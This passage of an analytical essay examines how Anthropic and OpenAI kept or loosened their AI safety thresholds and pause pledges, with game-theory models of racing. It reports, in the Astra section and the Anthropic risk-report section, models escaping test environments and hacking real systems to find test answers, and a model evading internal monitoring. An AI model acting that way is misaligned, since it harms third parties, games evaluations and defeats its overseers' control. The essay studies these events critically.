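Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third because they consider honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company would not follow.

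Their argument is weaker if the old promise had useful effects before any pause, and Anthropic believes that its requirements had already improved its safeguards years before a pause was in prospect. Williams and Freund themselves point out that the promise made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. The promise could therefore have been useful under less pressure, even if the company would probably have broken it under the greatest pressure.

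### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In the opening example, outsiders could not tell whether the directors had made a bad forecast or faced new circumstances. Anthropic has published enough to narrow the possibilities.

Several facts suggest that Anthropic made a bad forecast. Its 2023 escape clause shows that it had considered competition and expected to keep its promise against all but the worst rivals. Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that the highest levels of protection would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, but hoped that governments would see the danger in time to help. Like the shoppers who rated their obstacles accurately and still forecast success, Anthropic seems to have noticed the main obstacle without making its promise any less firm. However, this account of its thinking dates from 2026, and people tend to misremember their forecasts.

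Some circumstances did change. The American government moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible". But even if these developments made the promise unrealistic, Anthropic kept making it after they occurred. It renewed the promise in version 2.0, after RAND published its judgement in May 2024, and kept it in versions 2.1 and 2.2, after the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

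On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports. The ultimatum probably did not cause the new version, because Karnofsky had started working on the change long before.

Anthropic had expected its tests to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, but found that models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which the evidence could neither establish a serious risk nor rule one out. It helped fund a long laboratory trial in biology, but better models had come out by the time such studies finished. These problems are a good reason to change how the company measures danger, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company can decide in advance to treat an ambiguous result as a dangerous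 one. Anthropic had done this with ASL-3, adding the safeguards while it was still unsure whether they were needed.

There is also strong evidence that Anthropic and its audience understood the promise differently. Anthropic put the words "public commitment" on the first page and the escape clause in a footnote. The person who later led the rewrite argued for a change for about a year while the published policy still carried those words. He did not speak for the company, and a business is entitled to debate its policies privately, but anyone relying on the promise during that year would have wanted to know about the debate.

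The record suggests that Anthropic made its promise sincerely but with too much confidence, and that insiders came to regard it as provisional while many outsiders still took it as firm. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have paused, because the company never reached the point where it had to stop while its rivals carried on. Anthropic acknowledged this in the policy that removed the promise, but thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Diekmann's negotiators did much the same when they lowered their demands before meeting a tough opponent.

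Karnofsky himself published one of the clearest early warnings in September 2024, before he joined Anthropic, in the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He wrote that responsible developers might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, and he proposed an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals were close to building more capable models. He was describing a general weakness and did not estimate how likely any company was to abandon its commitments. Habryka says that many people also objected at the time that Anthropic's leaders could change the policy if they did not want to pause.

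### A newer forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely. He also makes another prediction about Anthropic, that it would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is vaguer than the promise of 2023, since he does not say what evidence would change the company's mind or who would judge that evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice the problem and then stop.

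The same essay announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

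In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin had already listed the loss of the pause commitment among his criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei defended the company's record by citing costly choices it had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks the company had little choice in several cases. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they are less useful to a government or a rival that needs to know beforehand when the company will hold back.

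In the autumn of 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. By December both had let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that neither was giving the full access it had promised, because doing so was expensive and they had intellectual property to protect. Anthropic must have known in September that it had secrets, but it may have underestimated how reluctant it would be to share them.

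### Promises to governments

Other companies have shorter records, but many have made promises to governments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies earned just over half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

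Wang and colleagues could score only what the companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have had good security that it never described. The commitments were so general that the researchers had to write their own scoring rules two years later, and different rules would have produced different scores. Companies could sign in 2023 without knowing exactly what they would have to do, which made it easy for them to expect to comply.

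The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check. They each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Eight of the signatories in METR's index had not published a full framework.

Pressure from rivals is a poor explanation for these failures, because writing a framework does not delay a product and the signatories had nine months' notice. Some may have meant to write one and never got round to it, while others may mainly have wanted the goodwill that came with signing. The agreement did not penalise companies for missing the deadline.

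The larger developers published frameworks, but several have since loosened them. In its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their commitments to pause. Meta's promise had been one of the plainest in the industry.

The institute campaigns as well as grading companies. It organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 18 November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement. Readers might reasonably discount the institute's overall grades for this reason, since they depend on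 judgement. They have less reason to discount its finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old framework with its new one.

Soon after version 3.0 came out, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The institute's finding is consistent with that, but Anthropic cannot have started the trend by itself, because in April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals.

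## What happened when models came near the thresholds?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to keep while a company's models are harmless. Between May 2025 and September 2026, some models at Anthropic and OpenAI came close enough to a threshold for the companies' own rules to become burdensome. Anthropic had to add safeguards and defend its judgements, and OpenAI stopped some of its training.

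### A precaution in May 2025

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it had not decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold for helping to make biological and similar weapons.

Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it expected that a later one soon might, so it began preparing early, as it recounts in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Unlike the directors in the opening example, who had a finished model but needed another three months for the safeguards, Anthropic had the safeguards ready at the same time as the model, so caution did not keep Opus 4 off the market. The safeguards still required more than 100 security controls and extra computing power for filters, which would block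 some innocent questions by mistake.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) without something like its policy. The filters used for this needed help from people all over the company. Engineers had to build them into the product, someone had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and firms that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky says they cooperated because the goal was public and an officer was responsible for it.

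He is less sure that the result was worth the effort, and he suspects the security work drew attention away from duller precautions that would have protected the company more broadly. His account is the informed opinion of someone who helped run the policy, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. But the commitment seems to have had its effect through months of preparation, well before anyone had to decide whether to launch.

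The safeguards also had a large gap. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap still existed when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low in that report and later corrected the rating to low. For at least part of the time after the activation, Anthropic was not applying all the safeguards it thought it was, and outsiders had no way to know.

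### How an expensive "then" affects the "if"

ASL-3 was demanding but achievable. The next level was harder, because people at Anthropic generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar.

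A simple calculation shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose that failing to respond to a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and that adding a safeguard would do 5 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. A decision-maker should add the safeguard if she thinks the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. If the only permitted response is a pause that would do 60 units of harm, she should want it only if she thinks the chance is above 60 per cent.

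A reviewer is supposed to determine what the model can do, and the consequences of a pause are not evidence about that. But if she knows that "yes" means a pause, she may want far more evidence before she says it. Making the consequence stricter can therefore make the threshold harder to trigger, even if its wording stays the same. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did with the advisers whose private valuations drifted towards their clients' interests.

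Karnofsky says there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" at Anthropic, and similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on track. He thought that announcing a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

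Karnofsky's evidence that the pressure existed is better than his evidence that it had no effect. The advisers, too, knew their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. Karnofsky also had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because he was defending the decision to drop the rule that caused it. Still, an AI company does not obviously benefit when a senior employee says publicly that its staff felt pushed to find its models safe.

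### Asking the staff

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how much judgement can go into deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had been using to rule this out. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of work by a human expert.

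Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, some of whom had said other things that seemed inconsistent with those answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In the system card, the final count of staff who thought the model could meet the threshold, either already or within three months, was zero out of 16.

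Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic does not report checking the other 11. Some of those people may also have misunderstood the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation. Reviewing only the "yes" answers can only lower their number.

Anthropic had set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It wrote only that, if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many "yes" answers across most or all areas of its research. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, but this one deliberately included other staff. There is a good argument for this change, though people who use a model less may also know less about what it can do.

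METR examined the survey for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45. The form opened with a statement that staff's answers would be a main input to the determination, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought the wording could nudge people towards underrating the model.

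METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no clear answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this mostly on its own tests and on the months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review but did not.

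Mowshowitz reacted to the survey with "Yikes", but in *Claude Opus 4.6* he still thinks Anthropic was right to release the model and that other companies have worse procedures.

This determination also had little effect on what Anthropic had to do. For this threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The pressure that Karnofsky describes came from higher thresholds, where a "yes" would have meant a pause. Even if a survey with so many weaknesses could settle this question, one that could force a pause would need better evidence.

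In the same system card, Anthropic reported changing a pass mark for biological risk. In a trial, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, with or without the model's help, and graders counted up to 18 critical errors. Anthropic had previously registered an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the mark to 1.8 errors, which is harder for a model to reach. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the model would have missed either mark.

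The new mark may well be better, since even a few critical errors can ruin a protocol. But people using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 errors, only about one more than the old mark allowed. Anthropic moved the mark when its models were getting close to it, in the direction that made a burdensome finding less likely. Outsiders know about the change only because Anthropic disclosed it.

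Anthropic surveyed staff again about its more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to those respondents, as had happened before, but this time it did not.

The share of worrying answers was about the same as for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. With so few respondents, this could be chance. It could also mean that staff raise their standard for what a researcher does as the models improve, in which case the survey would never give much warning.

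By then, Anthropic had redefined the threshold. A model would now cross it if it could either replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The main evidence that Mythos Preview fell short was the judgement of the officer responsible for the policy, who had talked to employees and watched their work. Anthropic called this an informed decision but acknowledged that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

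In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its models had improved a great deal since February, which may be the whole explanation. But Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause, so saying it had met the threshold now committed it to much less.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model until safeguards are in place. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but was treating it as though it had.

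Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the California law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks. It said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

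OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report it released with the model.

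Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and OpenAI had not followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That argument is hard to answer, because a company that interprets a rule while launching the model it covers already knows which reading allows the launch. OpenAI may have intended its reading all along, but the timing makes that hard for anyone else to believe.

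OpenAI also treated two uncertainties about the model differently. It could not be sure that the model had reached High for cybersecurity, so it assumed that it had, which triggered safeguards that OpenAI was ready to apply. It admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy either, but there it assumed that the model fell short, so it did not need further safeguards.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models reportedly worked on their own for days during a break-in at another company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said those models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident does not prove that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

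### Astra

During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It would also reach Critical if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

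Calvin and Johnston both thought the models in the July incident appeared to have crossed this line, though Johnston acknowledged the possible defence that the models might not have exploited flaws of every severity. When Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*) asked, OpenAI did not say whether it thought the models had reached Critical, but it said it was reviewing the incident.

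On 4 August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, and demanded an immediate response (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). That week, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

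Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

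OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it officially designated Astra as Critical, using the same definition as on 7 August. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

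OpenAI, like Anthropic with ASL-3, took burdensome precautions while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. But by the time it formally rated the model Critical, it had also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The promise to halt therefore never applied to a model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical and could not yet protect. Even in August, the company continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, so on a literal reading of "halt further development", it only partly kept its promise.

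OpenAI also judged its own safeguards. When it tested attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other protections were meant to catch much of the rest. On the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitoring when testers told it to try. The company judged the remaining risk acceptable and did not need outside approval for that decision.

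### Why did OpenAI pause?

On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that Astra was Critical. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to give it time to secure the systems used for training. Neither post gives the pause's exact dates, but the incident probably started the slowdown, because OpenAI restricted some research immediately afterwards and an employee described a deliberate slowdown before the company announced the Astra finding.

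The threshold seems to have added to the delay. After 7 August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and on 18 August much of that work was still waiting to meet the standard. The finding may also help explain why the company held back the largest run for longer, although OpenAI attributes that more generally to new safety and security requirements.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company may already have been planning some of the changes, or it may have preferred to say it was following a plan rather than responding to an embarrassment.

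Other people were also pressing OpenAI to be careful. The attorneys general had written three days before the Astra announcement, and several senior safety staff had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggests that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Much of the pressure on OpenAI in August 2026 favored caution, whereas most of the pressure studied so far in experiments and company histories pushed people away from it.

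The events of August don't show how much the threshold alone influenced OpenAI, because there was also a break-in and a letter from law enforcement that month. OpenAI might have been just as careful with the test results alone, since it had promised to be, but we would need to see such a case to know.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. The two-week pause affected one stage of training on its newest models, though the largest run waited longer. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored, an ongoing expense separate from the pause.

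Forlini reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the hack. These don't include the cost of idle researchers or lost sales. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical. Since the company had not announced a release date, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. The pause may have been short, but it came while the company was competing with Anthropic and preparing to go public.

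### Karnofsky's forecast

On 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Karnofsky said he did not believe that any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down while its main rival carried on.

Whether this proves him wrong depends on words he did not define. OpenAI acted alone, but its framework was at most one of its reasons. A few weeks is also very short compared with the pause, possibly lasting years, that he thought Anthropic's old policy might require. His forecast held through the summer if "significant" means months, but if it means long enough to delay a company's largest training run, the forecast failed, or would have failed if the threshold had been the only cause. He could have avoided this ambiguity by specifying a number of weeks.

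The pause and Anthropic's training delay in November do count against the stronger view that competition makes any unilateral slowdown impossible. But both were short, and the companies chose the terms themselves, so neither shows what a company would do if its safeguards needed another year.

### Why Anthropic did not pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a Risk Report. Citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from very low to low. But it maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

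Anthropic also had an internal model, known as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model and that it had no plans to release. Staff used Model 2 heavily for programming and other work, so this was not a pause. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements.

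Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic would always notice such behaviour. During Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

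The two companies had also written different rules. OpenAI had a threshold for cybersecurity, so a strong result in that area obliged it to respond. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had no formal threshold for cyber ability at any level, even though the model had scored close to full marks on one of the company's main cyber tests. Cyber risk was still not among the main dangers covered by the August report. Anthropic could therefore have developed a model like Astra without triggering any comparable rule, and could truthfully have said that its policy did not require a pause.

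Mowshowitz thinks both companies have mostly made sensible decisions about what to release, but he no longer takes their thresholds literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to move the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a company to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers. He would still like companies to honour a threshold when they think it should not count, because that is when they are most likely to be rationalising.

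## What would make a threshold bind when rivals do not stop?

OpenAI slowed down for a few weeks in August 2026 while its main rival carried on, but no leading developer has had to stop for a year. Whether a company would stop for that long depends on what it would gain by continuing, which depends partly on its rivals.

Suppose the AI company's directors compare going ahead with pausing until their safeguards are ready. If the rival pauses, going ahead gains the company 2, from some early sales. If the rival goes ahead, going ahead gains the company 10, because pausing alone would lose it many of its customers for good. The table shows the gain from going ahead under different pledges, minus the penalty for breaking them. The company pauses when the figure is negative.

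| Pledge | Rival pauses | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +10 |
| Always pause, penalty 3 | −1 | +7 |
| Always pause, penalty 11 | −9 | −1 |
| Pause if the rival pauses, penalty 3 | −1 | +10 |

An unconditional pledge to pause holds whether or not the rival pauses only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 10. A pledge to pause if the rival pauses needs a penalty just above 2, but it does not apply if the rival goes ahead.

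The directors wrote their sentence about biological weapons in a quiet year. If they pictured a gain of 2 from breaking their word and an embarrassment of 3, they had good reason to expect to hold firm. But in the week of the rival's launch the gain was 10, which was more than the embarrassment they had expected.

If two companies both make the conditional pledge, it is stable for both to pause and also for both to go ahead. Once both have paused, each would lose 1 by restarting. If both are going ahead, neither is breaking its pledge, and each would lose 10 by stopping alone. The pledges can therefore keep a joint pause going, but something else, such as an agreed date, has to start it.

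### When the rival's conduct is hidden

A company can hold back its products while it trains stronger models in private, so its rival may not know whether it has paused. Suppose the directors think there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival has paused, and they will owe the penalty, F, only if it has. Going ahead then has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 2 and costing F, and a 20 per cent chance of gaining 10 with no penalty. The company keeps its pledge only if

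0.8 × (F − 2) > 0.2 × 10

which means that F must be above 4.5. If the directors think the chance is only 50 per cent, F must be above 12, which is more than an unconditional pledge needed.

The company's own breach may also go unnoticed. If outsiders would catch it half the time, the penalty has to double, from 4.5 to 9 in the first case. Better monitoring can therefore partly replace a larger penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause agreed between two countries, and works out how quickly they must detect and respond to a breach for the pause to hold.

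The directors also have to judge for themselves whether the rival has paused. In launch week, they would want to believe that it has not, because that would release them from the pledge. The advisers who valued a company in their clients' favour misjudged both the company's value and their own bias, and these directors would have even more at stake.

### What the race models add

Published models of AI races help explain where numbers like 2 and 10 might come from. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams gets a random skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

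Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is. If a team makes a small cut to its safety, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they choose full safety. Armstrong and his colleagues were also surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams learn both teams' skill levels, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

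Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, and only a slower pace is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, as with the two companies that made conditional pledges. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

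The two results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners, but in a longer race it also lets the team respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to the situation of a company considering a conditional pledge, since AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely.

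*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which players can make almost exactly the conditional pledge in the worked example. Pairs of developers race for a large prize, and unsafe work is faster and cheaper but may end in a disaster in which the developer loses everything. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would do better if all worked safely, but each developer has an incentive to work unsafely.

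The researchers let strategies spread by imitation. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy was to commit, work safely if the other side also committed, and punish a partner who broke the agreement. Punishment slowed both the cheat and the punisher. When it slowed them equally, some developers went on signing agreements and breaking them. Punishment by an outside institution had similar results, though weaker penalties again worked less well.

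AI companies are a handful of firms, not a large population copying its most successful members, and no safety framework gives a company the means to punish a rival. But people do seem to base their choices on what their rivals do. In the experiment where pairs of players acted out an AI race, Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce the pattern of choices with a small set of strategies that depended on what the opponent had done.

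### How much can one company do alone?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between one company's restraint and a rule for everyone. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them ruins all three, and arriving first improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

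A racing company would accept another month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require, because each company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds and fears losing the prize. A voluntary pledge to slow down would therefore fail, since every company would gain by speeding up again. If one company slowed down anyway, its rivals would slow only partly, and most of the benefit of a common rule would depend on their joining in.

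These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. The large role of competition therefore partly follows from these choices. The model also assumes that companies agree on how dangerous their work is. Real companies disagree, and one that sees little danger would have less reason to accept the common rule.

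One of Gan's results is useful for judging safety audits. Gan considers a rule that makes every company spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. The companies respond by racing faster, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. If they also kept to the pace that was best for them as a group, the chance would be 4 per cent.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By his account, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. He describes it as a promise of four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Such audits might make each model safer, but they would leave the 2 and the 10 in the worked example roughly unchanged.

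### What the companies promise about their rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy makes pledges that depend on what its competitors do. They apply mainly to models past the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which the company now says it has met. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safety, again delaying if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

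None of these pledges requires a delay in a close race with one careless rival. They also don't require one if every rival is careful but Anthropic cannot get strong evidence of this, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. The appendix does at least specify when a large lead would oblige Anthropic to slow down, which is when it would lose the least by doing so.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it said in August 2026 it would revise. It keeps its own requirements by default but may relax them if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Having to announce the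 adjustment slightly discourages OpenAI from making it, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

Clauses like this tie a company's standards to those of its rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that the whole industry could then weaken its standards. Each company could truthfully argue that its small step added little to the danger the others had already created.

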